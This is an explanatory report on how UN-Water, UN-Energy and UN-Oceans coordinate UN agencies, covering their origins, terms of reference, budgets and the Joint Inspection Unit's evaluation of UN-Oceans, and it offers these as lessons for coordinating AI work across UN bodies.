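# UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans: lessons for coordinating AI work across UN agencies

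## Why UN agencies need coordinating and who can do it

UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans are inter-agency mechanisms, meaning standing arrangements through which UN bodies coordinate their work on a shared subject while each keeps its own mandate, budget and governing body. A committee of senior UN officials set them up in 2003 and 2004 to follow up a world summit in Johannesburg. Many UN organisations worked on water, energy and the oceans, but none was in charge of any of the three. The same is true of artificial intelligence, and in 2020 the committee created a working group for it. The older mechanisms offer about two decades of evidence on what such arrangements can do.

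### Why the Secretary-General cannot give the orders

The Secretary-General runs the UN Secretariat, the UN's own staff. The wider UN system also includes about fifteen specialized agencies, among them the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the World Health Organization (WHO), UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Each agency is a legally separate organisation with its own founding treaty, and its member states control its governing body, its budget and the choice of its head. ITU was founded in 1865, eighty years before the UN. A Secretary-General who wanted FAO to close an irrigation programme could only ask FAO's director-general, who answers to FAO's member states.

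The UN's funds and programmes, such as the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), are more closely tied to the central UN. The General Assembly created them, and the Secretary-General appoints or nominates their heads. But they too have their own governing bodies and depend heavily on voluntary contributions.

A 1976 United Nations document records that the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for views on inspection and coordination both as chief administrative officer of the UN and as chairman of the committee in which the agency heads meet. The first job carries authority over staff, but the second carries very little authority. The Assembly's wording in resolution 66/259 reflects this. It wanted agency heads to comment faster on inspection reports, so it "encourages" the Secretary-General, as chair, to "invite" them to do so.

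### From the Charter to the Chief Executives Board

The UN Charter of 1945 made the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of member states, responsible for coordinating the agencies. *Comparing Global Coordination Mechanisms on Energy, Environment, and Water* (Schubert and Gupta, 2013) traces the later coordination mechanisms back to Articles 57 and 63. Under Article 63, ECOSOC may coordinate the agencies by consulting them and making recommendations to them, but it cannot order them to act. ECOSOC then established the Administrative Committee on Coordination (ACC), in which the heads of the organisations met under the Secretary-General.

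The committee's idea of coordination changed over the years. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2002), the early work concerned the relationship agreements between the UN and each agency. Attention then moved to the agencies' activities. At first, officials compiled "clear and comprehensive pictures" of what the whole system was already doing in a field. Later they tried to consult one another while programmes were still being planned. Subcommittees multiplied, one for each area of common concern. In the 1990s a series of global conferences gave the agencies shared goals, and a first round of cuts to the subcommittees began. The Administrative Committee on Coordination (1993) was already arguing for a limited number of standing bodies, with the option of convening temporary working groups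 for particular tasks.

The larger reform came in 2000 and 2001. Two senior committees, one for management and one for programmes, replaced the layers beneath the agency heads. The second, the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), matters most here. Schubert and Gupta describe it as paying particular attention to cross-sector subjects that have no lead agency. In October 2001 the ACC became the Chief Executives Board (CEB). According to the Board's 2002 report, the change from "Committee" to "Board" signalled that the heads had moved from merely exchanging information to sharing a collective responsibility. ECOSOC's *Further consideration of the annual overview report* (2001) approved the new name "without the change in its mandate", so the body's legal powers stayed the same.

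### The review of 2001

As part of this reform, the agency heads reviewed their subcommittees. They wanted a "zero-based" review, which would start from what the organisations need to do together and give no weight to existing activity, according to a December 2000 paper from the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination.

They did not agree on what followed from that, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Summary of the conclusions of the Administrative Committee on Coordination* (2001). HLCP proposed that the existing groups might continue coordinating, though not necessarily as its standing bodies. It also wanted one new working group on operational activities, and more time to decide about several others, including those on women and on statistics. Some agency heads objected that a zero-based review meant retaining none of the old bodies. Others thought it allowed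 for a few permanent ones where the need was continuous. The first view prevailed, and all existing subsidiary bodies were to cease by the end of 2001. Ad hoc, time-bound, task-oriented arrangements, usually under a lead agency, would replace them. A group could still continue as an expert body, as long as it no longer counted as a subsidiary of the ACC.

This fit poorly with what governments had asked for three months earlier. ECOSOC's July decision, *Annual overview report of the Administrative Committee on Coordination* (2001), invited the agency heads to make sure the reform strengthened inter-agency bodies with specific mandates from governments, especially those that followed up UN conferences. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-Level Committee on Programmes at its sixth session* (2003) recalls that the heads acted because they had little time to review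 the many reports from standing bodies and wanted to keep their own meetings for strategic questions. They did not intend to discourage joint work in particular fields.

Some of the old committees soon returned under other names. The Board's annual report for 2001 shows that by May 2002 an Inter-Agency Network on Women and Gender Equality had replaced the committee on that subject, and a Standing Committee on Nutrition had replaced the Subcommittee on Nutrition. Consultations on oceans and on water had started, but the agencies were waiting for the Johannesburg summit before settling anything.

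### Three subjects without an owner

The World Summit on Sustainable Development met in Johannesburg in 2002. Its Plan of Implementation reaffirmed the goal of halving, by 2015, the share of people without safe drinking water, and added the same goal for basic sanitation. It also set targets for fish stocks and marine protection, and called for joint action on energy. Governments wanted the UN system to help carry out the plan. Many UN bodies worked in each field but none had overall responsibility for it, for reasons that differed from field to field.

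Many UN agencies work on water. FAO works on irrigation, WHO on disease and drinking water, and UNESCO on hydrology, while the World Bank lends money for infrastructure. By 2002, 24 UN entities were coordinating their water programmes through an informal group, according to the 2003 report of the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. An agency that took over all of this work would have had to absorb parts of most of the others.

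The division of labour on the oceans has a basis in treaty law. *Evaluation of UN-Oceans* (Zahran and Inomata, 2012) points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives certain functions to the Secretary-General, refers repeatedly to "competent international organizations", and names FAO, the International Maritime Organization, UNEP and UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission. Separate agencies were already responsible for fishing, shipping, pollution and marine science before anyone asked who was responsible for the sea as a whole.

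The UN had no agency for energy as a whole. The only UN organisation devoted to energy was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose field is nuclear. Schubert and Gupta attribute this partly to energy security, because most states did not want to hand control to an international agency. According to the 2003 report of the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, the World Bank lent for power supply, the UN Industrial Development Organization worked on factories, FAO worked on wood fuel and energy crops, and UNESCO had promoted renewables since 1952. Each took its own approach, and no system-wide approach had emerged. An earlier task force on energy had agreed on general principles before Johannesburg but then failed to agree on any mechanism for coordination. This looks like the hardest of the three gaps for a coordinating body to fill, since governments left it partly on purpose.

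### What the committee decided in September 2003

HLCP took up the summit's requests on 18 and 19 September 2003 at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. Its background paper listed several models already in use. A single agency could lead, as FAO did for an online atlas of the oceans. Agencies with similar expertise could work through a joint expert group. Agencies could also found a joint programme, as they had with UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV/AIDS, or form temporary teams on single issues.

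The committee treated the three subjects differently, and only one of them left the meeting with a mechanism already at work:

- On water, it confirmed a group that already existed. When the agency heads abolished the old Subcommittee on Water Resources, its members had simply gone on meeting informally, and since October 2002 they had used the name "UN Water".
- On oceans, it approved a new Oceans and Coastal Areas Network, building on another abolished subcommittee. The network first met in Paris in January 2005 and later took the name UN-Oceans, as the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report of the First Inter-Agency Meeting of UN-Oceans* (2005) records.
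- On energy, it only asked a subgroup to review current activities and propose arrangements by spring 2004. UN system energy experts met in Rome that April, according to the *Report of the Ad Hoc Task Force on Energy* (2004).

Schubert and Gupta date UN-Energy to 2003 and its first meeting to July 2004. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's own page, *UN-Energy*, gives 2004 for its creation, which fits the September 2003 decision better.

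HLCP faced conflicting demands over oceans. Governments at Johannesburg had asked for an "effective, transparent and regular" coordination mechanism, and the General Assembly had endorsed the request in December 2002. The agency heads had meanwhile turned against permanent bodies with fixed meetings. HLCP chose an open-ended network with a steering group that would meet "as required" and temporary task groups that would handle specific projects.

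The committee set up no mechanism for the fourth subject on its agenda, sustainable consumption and production. UNEP and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs were already leading that work, and the committee left it with them.

### Exchanging information, planning jointly and steering

Coordination covers at least three activities, which require very different things of the agencies. Suppose a farming agency plans forty irrigation wells in a dry district, and a health agency plans thirty drinking-water wells there, over the same aquifer, with neither aware of the other's plan.

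If the two present their plans at an annual meeting, they exchange information and learn about the overlap. One may then change its plans, but the meeting doesn't oblige either to do so, and both may still drill.

Joint planning starts earlier and costs more. Staff from both agencies meet before the budgets are final, split the cost of one groundwater survey, and agree on fifty wells placed to serve both farms and households. Each agency still has to get its share approved through its own process, and either can walk away, but the arrangement holds because both are better off with it.

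If the survey showed that the aquifer could support only the thirty drinking-water wells, the farming agency would have to drop its project, even though its staff, donor and government partner all want to go ahead. Getting it to stop would be steering, which means making members change, merge or drop activities even when they would rather continue. The farming agency's governing body could do that, and so could the donor by withdrawing the money, but other agencies could only try to persuade it.

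The 2003 report reprints eight general objectives for inter-agency mechanisms that HLCP had considered. Two are to serve as a clearinghouse for policy and programme information and to encourage collaboration on projects to avoid duplication. The others concern publicity, coherent policy, research links, links between global and national work, capacity-building, and monitoring progress towards agreed goals. None gives a mechanism any power over a member that declines to cooperate, although Schubert and Gupta describe the idea behind such bodies as a power to steer others to increase synergies and reduce duplication.

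### The Joint Inspection Unit

The UN system has an independent body, the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), that can investigate all these organisations together. Its eleven inspectors have "the broadest powers of investigation". The General Assembly made the JIU permanent in resolution 31/192 of 1976, and it is formally a subsidiary of the Assembly and of the governing body of each agency that has accepted its statute. The Geneva Internet Platform's *Joint Inspection Unit* puts the number of participating organisations at 28.

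The Joint Inspection Unit has much more power to investigate than to change anything. Under Article 5 of its statute, its inspectors may propose reforms but may not make decisions or interfere in the services they inspect. The head of the organisation must distribute each report to the member states, with or without comments, as the Joint Inspection Unit (1999) stressed in a note on its own impact. The head must also tell the inspectors what decisions followed, according to the Unit's *Tracking Recommendations*. Under Article 12, quoted in the Unit's *JIU Recommendations*, no one has to carry out a recommendation until the organisation's own competent body has approved it.

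An inspection can therefore lead to steering if governments act on it. UN Today gives the example of UNAIDS. Its governing board set up a working group to follow up on a 2019 JIU review and later agreed to create an independent oversight committee, which started in 2022. An inter-agency mechanism has no such board, so when Zahran and Inomata inspected UN-Oceans, they had to split five recommendations, addressing some to the Secretary-General, as chair of the CEB, and the rest to the General Assembly and the members' separate governing bodies.

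## What the founding documents and budgets show

The terms of reference of UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans set out each mechanism's purpose, membership, leadership and procedures. None gives the mechanism power to overrule a member. The three differ in leadership, staffing and funding. UN-Water has a trust fund and employs its own staff, while UN-Energy and UN-Oceans have depended mostly on resources lent by their members.

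Governments owe assessed contributions to the regular budget of each UN organisation they belong to. They also make voluntary contributions, often for a purpose they choose, and these are what a trust fund holds. A mechanism with a trust fund can hire full-time staff, but only while donors keep giving. An official on loan from an agency has a more secure salary but also reports to a manager at that agency.

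### UN-Water's terms of reference

When HLCP confirmed UN-Water in 2003, it asked the members to write the terms themselves. The resulting *Terms of reference* state that UN-Water's main purpose is to "complement and add value to existing programmes and projects", so the programmes stayed with the agencies. The subject was very wide, from groundwater and farming to sanitation and water-related disasters, but the tasks were fairly modest. UN-Water was to identify priorities for joint action, circulate positions its members shared, exchange information, and give governments one place to ask about the UN's work on water.

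In the earlier example of the wells, UN-Water could have made sure that the farming and health agencies knew of each other's plans and helped them organise a joint survey. It could not have stopped either agency from drilling, and it could not have drilled wells itself because its founding terms ruled out direct implementation. In individual countries, its role was largely to communicate with the UN teams already there.

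The members elected a chair and vice-chair from among themselves, by rotation and normally for two years. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) provided the secretariat. Questions that needed guidance from the agency heads went to the CEB through HLCP. The founding terms had no voting rule and no provision for funding.

UN-Water's *Terms of Reference* (2019) filled some of these gaps. Each member now sends a Senior Programme Manager, and these managers form the governing body. They approve the work programme and budget, set policy and evaluate joint products. They meet twice a year and conduct business electronically in between. There is still no voting rule and no procedure for conflicts between members' programmes. The managers govern UN-Water's own activities, while each member's programmes remain under that member's governing body.

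Companies, charities and professional associations can become partners if the managers approve them. Partners join the expert groups and speak at meetings, but they cannot vote because they have no seat among the managers. Partners include WaterAid, a charity, and AquaFed, a federation of private water operators.

The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank that publishes accounts of UN-Water's meetings, puts UN-Water's membership at 36 UN bodies and 52 partners in its *Summary report, 24–26 March 2026* (2026). Water is central to the work of some UN members, such as FAO and WHO, and presumably a sideline for others, such as the Office for Outer Space Affairs. Each UN member has one manager in the governing body.

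Since 2012 UN-Water has had a higher-ranking chair, the head of a UN organisation, according to its work programme for 2024–25 (UN-Water, 2024). The agency heads now consult within the CEB to choose the chair from among themselves, and the managers elect only the vice-chair. As of March 2026 the chair was Alvaro Lario, president of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). An agency head can raise water directly with the other agency heads, which an elected programme manager could not. But Lario also runs IFAD, and chairing UN-Water gives him no authority over FAO or WHO.

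Meeting records show that the managers do decide matters such as campaign themes. In March 2026 a UNESCO official proposed "Technology and Innovation for Water" as the theme for the UN's two water and sanitation days in 2028. IISD reports that some speakers thought this a poor choice for a year when governments would be negotiating the next set of global development goals. After a closed session the theme became "Water for the Future / Sanitation for the Future". So the members can turn down a colleague's proposal, at least on a joint campaign. They use softer language when asking one another for resources. At the same meeting, participants "invited" members and partners to contribute money and expertise to a training initiative.

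### What UN-Water's trust fund pays for

UN-Water set up its trust fund in 2010 at the Geneva office of the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which manages money and projects for other UN bodies. Around 2012 the fund handled about US$2 million a year. UN-Water's indicative core budget for 2024 and 2025 together was $8,627,560, or about $4.3 million a year.

The increase is smaller than it looks because UN-Water made some items, worth about $2.5 million including overheads, conditional on having enough funding or the necessary mandate. Without them, the budget was about $3.1 million a year, roughly 50% more than in 2012 before adjusting for inflation. These are also planning figures and do not show what donors gave. However, the total leaves out money that donors earmark for particular work, such as the annual *World Water Development Report*, which UNESCO publishes, and much of the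 monitoring of Sustainable Development Goal 6, the UN's 2030 goal on water and sanitation.

About $3 million of the two-year budget was for staff. It covered seven posts:

- a chief technical adviser
- a communications manager
- a fundraising and partnerships officer
- a programme officer
- two technical officers
- an administrative assistant

It also paid part of the cost of a junior officer from Sweden. Earmarked money was to pay for two more posts, a monitoring officer and another assistant. These people make up the Technical Advisory Unit, UN-Water's core staff. UN-Water's secretary is a senior official of DESA, and the 36 programme managers work for their own agencies. The core staff can prepare meetings and draft documents, but the members have most of the expertise and carry out nearly all the activity in the field.

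UN-Water also budgeted $480,000 for branding, editing, translation and outreach, up to $300,000 for World Water Day and World Toilet Day, and $420,000 for UNOPS to manage the fund. Meetings of the governing body and its steering group needed only $40,000 because members mostly cover their own costs. UN-Water allotted $30,000 to assess how well UN bodies coordinate their water work within countries. The inventory of which member does what, the tool that deals most directly with overlap, had no separate budget, though the core staff may well maintain it as part of their ordinary work.

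UN-Water could not use this fund to reward agencies that merge their programmes, however large the fund was. An annex to its terms, the "Dos and Don'ts", bars it from becoming a financing mechanism for members' projects and from acting as if it were an independent organisation. The rule protects members from a new competitor for donors' money, but it also prevents UN-Water from using funding to influence them, as a donor could in the example of the wells. The fund is also small compared with the money sought by the drought programme that the World Meteorological Organization supports, which was developing eight funding proposals worth about $280 million in early 2026, according to IISD.

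The small staff also limits how much UN-Water can take on. One of its groups tries to get water issues included in the work of the three environmental treaties from the 1992 Rio summit, on climate, biodiversity and desertification. At the autumn 2025 meeting, a member said the group lacked the capacity to follow the biodiversity and desertification talks, according to IISD's *Summary report, 30 September* (2025). Six months later, the group was still working mainly on climate.

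### The water strategy of 2024

In September 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a water and sanitation strategy covering the whole UN system, and the UN launched it in July 2024. The strategy is probably the largest change in UN-Water's role since 2003, because governments requested it and the Secretary-General assigned the UN-Water chair to lead its implementation.

UN-Water's *Collaborative Implementation Plan 2025-2028* (2025) divides the work into two kinds. One consists of six joint "priority collaborative actions", which cover common messages, the case for a water goal after 2030, joint programmes in individual countries, the three Rio treaties, data, and the UN water conferences of 2026 and 2028. Their indicative budget for 2025 and 2026 was $2.6 million, to come from the trust fund. This money is part of UN-Water's regular work programmes, so it can't simply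 be added to the figures above.

The other kind, "contributing actions", are those that members carry out on their own or in smaller groups. By April 2025, members and partners had submitted more than 150. Submission is optional, and each organisation plans, pays for and is accountable for its own actions. UN-Water has not calculated their total cost because some submissions had no budget. The database of these actions may help agencies find partners, but it can also fill up with projects the agencies would have carried out anyway.

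Under the plan, the heads of the member organisations are to meet once a year, chaired by the UN-Water chair, to review progress, agree on priorities and address gaps. This gives coordination a higher-level forum than the managers' meetings, but the plan provides no way to enforce a priority on a member that disagrees. Members and partners are "mutually accountable" for the joint actions, and the group in charge of each action writes the workplan, allocates the money and tracks progress.

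UN-Water's indicators mostly measure activity. In the 2024–25 programme, UN-Water proposed to count the international processes it contributed to, the briefs it published and downloads. One indicator for coordination was the number of meetings on a framework for speeding up progress on Goal 6, with a baseline of zero and a target of "as necessary". An agency could attend all of those meetings without changing its own programme. Terms of reference and budgets cannot show whether members behaved as the terms of reference set out. That would require comparing members' plans before and after, or asking the people who ran the programmes.

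Preparations for the UN Water Conference of December 2026, which the United Arab Emirates and Senegal agreed to host, show some of what UN-Water does in practice. Its members offered to help write background papers for the conference's six main discussions. At a workshop in Rome in March, they compared early outlines and looked for overlaps and gaps, which is joint planning in the sense used earlier. But some basic questions were raised late. According to IISD, speakers noted that many details of who was responsible for what among the hosts, the governments chairing the discussions and the agencies writing the papers were coming up for the first time.

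### UN-Energy: a network that depends on its leaders' agencies

UN-Energy describes itself as a subsidiary of the CEB that reports to HLCP, even though the agency heads decided in 2001 to abolish standing subsidiaries. It also calls itself the UN's "primary agent" for collaboration on energy.

UN-Energy's tasks resemble UN-Water's. It shares information, keeps an overview of current and planned work, promotes joint programmes, and advises governments on behalf of the UN system. Any UN organisation with an interest in energy may join. The original arrangement provided for a chair at a high policy level and a vice-chair at expert level, each serving for two years. Members meet about three times a year, by video or in person, to coordinate activities and discuss progress. The description of UN-Energy contains no decision rule or budget.

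UN-Energy divided its work into thematic clusters on access to energy, renewable energy and energy efficiency, each led by member agencies. This gave the work to organisations that already had the expertise, but a cluster could do only as much as its lead agencies were willing to staff. DESA supplied the secretariat, and UN-Energy relied on the chair's agency for further support. Around 2012 that was the UN Industrial Development Organization, whose director-general, Kandeh Yumkella, chaired UN-Energy. An interested chair could bring in staff and political attention, but because the chair rotated, the next agency might not do the same.

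By 2022 UN-Energy had moved to two co-chairs: Achim Steiner, who headed UNDP until 2025, and Damilola Ogunbiyi, the Secretary-General's special representative for Sustainable Energy for All, an organisation that promotes the UN's energy goal. The shared leadership drew on the resources of both organisations, which may have made UN-Energy less dependent on either one.

UN-Energy has also taken on more public work. Its website lists a "Plan of Action Towards 2025", whose target year has now passed, and "Energy Compacts", which are voluntary pledges by governments, companies and others. UN-Energy's *Accelerate Action* describes how members run joint programmes that draw on each participant's strengths, aiming to avoid duplication. Such programmes can do this where two agencies both want to cooperate, but they help little where an agency prefers to keep a separate programme.

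### UN-Oceans: terms approved by governments

UN-Oceans began as the loosest of the three. It had a coordinator from one of the member agencies instead of a chair, and the coordinator did the job on top of other duties. It had no budget, so any money for joint work had to come from the members taking part.

The General Assembly approved new terms of reference for UN-Oceans in resolution 68/70 of December 2013, after a critical inspection by the Joint Inspection Unit. Governments have not approved terms of reference for UN-Water or UN-Energy. The UN Legal Counsel and the Division for Ocean Affairs and the Law of the Sea, the Secretariat office that handles the law of the sea convention, took over coordination of UN-Oceans. They serve as its "focal point" and brief member states on its work.

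This gave UN-Oceans a permanent home and staff whose salaries do not depend on a rotating coordinator's agency, but those staff work for the Secretariat and have many other duties. The new terms did not come with a trust fund like UN-Water's.

UN-Oceans is open to UN organisations with responsibilities for the oceans and to the International Seabed Authority, a separate treaty body that regulates mining of the deep seabed. Participants are to strengthen coordination, tell one another regularly about current and planned activities, and exchange methods and experience. They also help prepare the Secretary-General's annual reports on the oceans. Their work must respect the law of the sea convention, each organisation's area of competence and the priorities its governing body has set.

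That condition limits how far coordination can go. Under the terms, FAO and UNEP would tell each other early about projects on the same stretch of coast, but neither could make the other merge or drop a project. The Assembly made UN-Oceans more answerable to governments as a group, but did not change how authority is divided among the agencies.

### The UN80 reform

All three mechanisms now face a wider reform, the UN80 Initiative, which Secretary-General António Guterres launched in March 2025 during a severe funding shortage. According to the United Nations' May 2026 progress report, *UN80 Initiative* (2026), core contributions to the UN system from the main donor countries fell by 27 per cent between 2024 and 2025, the largest cut on record. UN-Water is exposed to such cuts through both its own trust fund and its members. Its implementation plan already mentioned a decline in many UN bodies'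 budgets for water and sanitation.

According to the same report, over 200 inter-agency mechanisms and task forces were under review. Guterres wants arrangements that clarify responsibility and support common action without adding "avoidable coordination burdens". The review was still in progress in May 2026, and the report announced no decision on UN-Water, UN-Energy or UN-Oceans.

A separate part of UN80 deals with the environment. The heads of UNEP and of the UN climate convention's secretariat lead it, according to the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026), and its early findings pointed to fragmentation. IISD's *UN80 Update Addresses Efforts to Reform Environmental Governance* (2026) reports that speakers at a June 2026 briefing presented a preliminary recommendation to use UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans to target coordination. They expected the final report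 to be ready for the General Assembly in September. The recommendation suggests that the reformers see the three as useful, but it came with no new powers or money for them.

UN-Water's members have presented it as an example of what the UN80 reform is trying to achieve. Several speakers made that case to governments in October 2025, while Germany's representative pointed to the challenges the reform posed for UN-Water, according to IISD. Sweden's representative wanted "a bold, well-funded proposal that focuses on its core mandate". Kazakhstan has proposed a dedicated water agency, and its deputy foreign minister told a March 2026 meeting that existing international law on water was not fit for purpose.

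A stronger institutional form would not necessarily make a mechanism more secure. UNAIDS, the joint programme that HLCP considered as a model in 2003, has its own board and a much stronger identity than any of the three mechanisms, but the United Nations report calls for a decision in 2026 to merge it into other UN bodies. UN-Oceans has no trust fund or staff of its own, so there is much less to cut.

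The table compares the arrangements at about 2012 with the most recent ones on record.

| Mechanism | Leadership | Staff | Money | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-Water, about 2012 | An agency head, from 2012 | DESA secretary; staff on trust fund money | Trust fund, about $2 million a year | CEB, through HLCP |
| UN-Water, 2024–26 | An agency head, chosen after consultation in the CEB | DESA secretary; seven core-funded posts in the 2024–25 budget | Voluntary; planned core budget of $4.3 million a year, $1.2 million of it conditional | CEB, through HLCP |
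| UN-Energy, about 2012 | Rotating chair and vice-chair | DESA; help from the chair's agency | Support from members | CEB, through HLCP |
| UN-Energy, since 2022 | Two co-chairs in 2022 | DESA secretariat | No core budget in its public description | CEB, through HLCP |
| UN-Oceans, about 2012 | Coordinator from a member agency | On loan from members | No budget | CEB, through HLCP |
| UN-Oceans, since the 2013 terms | UN Legal Counsel as focal point | Law of the sea division of the UN Secretariat | No trust fund; members' own resources | Member states, through the General Assembly |

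## What the Joint Inspection Unit found at UN-Oceans

In December 2011 the General Assembly asked the Joint Inspection Unit to review UN-Oceans. In the same resolution it asked UN-Oceans to draft new terms of reference to make its work more transparent to governments. UN-Oceans had also proposed itself for inspection. Zahran and Inomata, the two inspectors, did most of their work before the Rio+20 conference on sustainable development in June 2012 and finished just after it.

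The Office of Internal Oversight Services, which audits and inspects the UN Secretariat, had already evaluated the UN's coordinating bodies as a group in 2009. It did so for the Committee for Programme and Coordination, a committee of governments. According to the United Nations' *Projet de rapport* (2009), the committee discussed the evaluation on 11 June that year. The Office followed up the committee's recommendations in its *Triennial review of the implementation of recommendations* (2012). But the Office's authority covers only bodies under the Secretary-General, so it could not have inspected FAO's or UNESCO's ocean work, whereas the Joint Inspection Unit could put the same questions to all the agencies.

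### Who answered the inspectors

Zahran and Inomata sent a questionnaire to all 14 members, counting DESA and the law of the sea division as one because both belong to the UN Secretariat. Eleven replied. The inspectors also sent questionnaires to 48 coastal and island states, of which 14 answered. They interviewed officials in seven cities and met representatives of seven governments, including Japan, Norway and the United States.

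The World Tourism Organization told the inspectors that it was not involved in UN-Oceans and asked them to send no more questions. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity never responded, even though one of its officials reported for a UN-Oceans task force that August. Other members said they rarely took part.

The inspectors also ran a survey, which they called a mapping exercise. They asked each member to list its projects on oceans and coasts over the previous five years, and to say which international goals each project served and whether another member had taken part. After numerous reminders, eleven members listed a total of 488 projects and programmes. The World Meteorological Organization, whose head was chairing UN-Water at the time, gave an interview but was not among the eleven.

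UN-Oceans should already have had such a list. Its original terms of reference included reviewing its members' relevant programmes, and Zahran and Inomata considered a survey of activities the first step towards avoiding overlap. But seven years after its first meeting, UN-Oceans had never carried out a survey, which the inspectors attributed to a lack of resources.

The list is incomplete. FAO pointed out that it had submitted only some of its major projects. The inspectors did not evaluate individual projects, and they gave no example of two members duplicating each other's work. Their evidence shows how UN-Oceans operated, but it doesn't show how much duplication there was among its members.

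### Coordination in spare time

The coordinator at UNDP and the deputy coordinator at UNEP ran UN-Oceans in their spare time. Without a travel budget, members could meet in person only when another event had already brought them to the same city. This worked fairly well for FAO, UNDP, UNEP, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and a few others that attend many of the same conferences, but badly for the International Labour Organization (ILO), which usually doesn't.

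ILO's absence held back work on some subjects. When members discussed whether UN-Oceans should cover piracy and the welfare of seafarers, they noted that such subjects would advance further if ILO were more active (UN-Oceans, 2012). Zahran and Inomata likewise thought the terms of reference favoured environmental protection and neglected labour, shipping and security at sea.

Zahran and Inomata found that members spent most of the annual meetings presenting what their own agencies had done, which left little time to plan anything together. The record of the tenth meeting, a one-day session in Yeosu, South Korea, on 11 August 2012, supports this. Most of it consists of news from individual agencies and task forces, including updates on ballast water rules and on mugs and pins made for an anniversary of the law of the sea convention. The entry under "Future directions for UN-Oceans" reads "No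 discussion at this time". The record includes no case of a member changing a project after hearing about another member's work, but members did discuss new terms of reference at some length.

Members relied on email between meetings. Some complained that the volume was unmanageable, and people ignored or deleted messages on topics they found irrelevant. UN-Oceans had no rules for setting priorities or making decisions, so smaller members worried that larger ones would dominate. One interviewee told the inspectors that the agendas of six or seven organisations determined the priorities for everyone.

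UN-Oceans depended heavily on the interest of individual officials and organisations. The inspectors heard of one organisation that had been active in other ocean forums and might have joined UN-Oceans, but the official responsible retired and the successor was not interested. FAO hosted the UN-Oceans website and paid most of the cost of the UN Atlas of the Oceans, an online reference work, with small contributions from a few other members. If FAO had lost interest, UN-Oceans might have lost most of its public presence.

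### A low priority for agency heads

Zahran and Inomata concluded that line managers, agency heads and governing bodies all gave UN-Oceans low priority. The inspectors heard of many occasions when it had apparently been sidelined or even discouraged from functioning as a UN mechanism.

The April 2012 draft of the Secretary-General's Oceans Compact, a plan for the UN's ocean work, gave UN-Oceans the job of coordinating the plan's implementation. But a group of experts wrote the draft under HLCP's coordination, and nobody asked UN-Oceans to lead the drafting or even to take part as a body. Most UN-Oceans members could comment through their own organisations. The International Seabed Authority could not, because it does not belong to HLCP.

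Members were meanwhile setting up other arrangements for work on oceans. The World Bank had started a Global Partnership for Oceans, with support from FAO, UNDP, UNEP and UNESCO's oceanographic commission. According to UN-Oceans, over 100 organisations helped launch the partnership at Rio+20, and it planned its own fund for grants, loans and equity investments. Nine of UN-Oceans' 14 members also belonged to an older expert group on marine pollution. The inspectors criticised the founders of UN-Oceans for never working out how it would avoid overlapping with such groups.

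The inspectors also identified what they called a fundamental flaw in the conception of UN-Oceans, which was that no single body set priorities for all its members. Money alone would not fix this. Under its terms of reference, UN-Oceans had to follow the goals of the Johannesburg summit, the Millennium Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2015) and the priorities of every member's governing body. Those priorities diverged, partly because governments were inconsistent. A country's fisheries ministry might send the delegates to FAO while its transport ministry sent those to IMO, and the two could ask for different things. A secretariat could point out such conflicts but would have no authority to settle them.

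Even so, the inspectors mostly blamed a lack of time and money, and described most members as highly motivated. But I think organisations the size of FAO or the World Bank can afford a few plane tickets a year.

 The shortage looks at least partly like another sign of how little the agency heads cared about UN-Oceans.

### What the members did achieve

UN-Oceans worked through task forces, which Zahran and Inomata thought had coordinated a good deal in their chosen fields. They listed ten, three of which had closed by 2009. The task force formed after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami brought together UNESCO's oceanographic commission and seven other bodies. The inspectors credited it with successfully introducing early warning systems in the region and with guidelines that officials translated into several languages. It ended in 2006. Its task was clear and urgent and had an obvious lead agency,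 so it may have been easier to coordinate than most.

Four members also wrote *A Blueprint for Ocean and Coastal Sustainability*, a set of ten proposals for Rio+20, but did not publish it under the UN-Oceans name. Some interviewees thought that publications like this reflected the agendas of a few members, or that other members had no mandate to make such recommendations. The inspectors regretted that UN-Oceans had missed the publicity.

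It's hard to know how much of this cooperation to credit to UN-Oceans. Members gave the inspectors varying answers, but some said they would have worked with other UN organisations anyway. The inspectors found no activity carried out solely in the name of UN-Oceans. Interviewees also admitted that members told each other about their plans but then each decided for itself whether to do anything about an overlap. Zahran and Inomata considered this information sharing rather than "real" coordination.

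### How many projects were joint?

The best-known number in the evaluation is that 14% of the members' projects were joint. In their summary, Zahran and Inomata wrote that "only 14 per cent" were, which suggests that members carried out the other 86% alone. Their own chart shows something different:

| Answer in the survey | Share of projects | Approximate number out of 488 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint with another member | 14% | 68 |
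| Carried out alone | 29% | 142 |
| Not specified | 57% | 278 |

For more than half of the projects, nobody stated whether another member had taken part. Among the roughly 210 projects with an answer, 68 were joint, or about a third. There is no particular reason to think the unspecified projects resembled these, so the joint share of the whole list could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the unspecified projects were joint, to 71%, if all of them were.

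Neither extreme is likely. An agency with a partner to name would probably have named it more often than not, which would put the true share below a third. This is a guess about how busy officials fill in forms, and it can't be checked against the survey. The blanks show that many officials either didn't have this information to hand or didn't bother to supply it, and either is a poor sign for coordination.

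The result could also have depended heavily on how the World Bank filled in the column on partners. When the inspectors sorted the activities by type, 39% were investments, which they attributed largely to the Bank's portfolio. The count gave a large loan the same weight as a small workshop, and a project with two partners could have appeared on both partners' lists.

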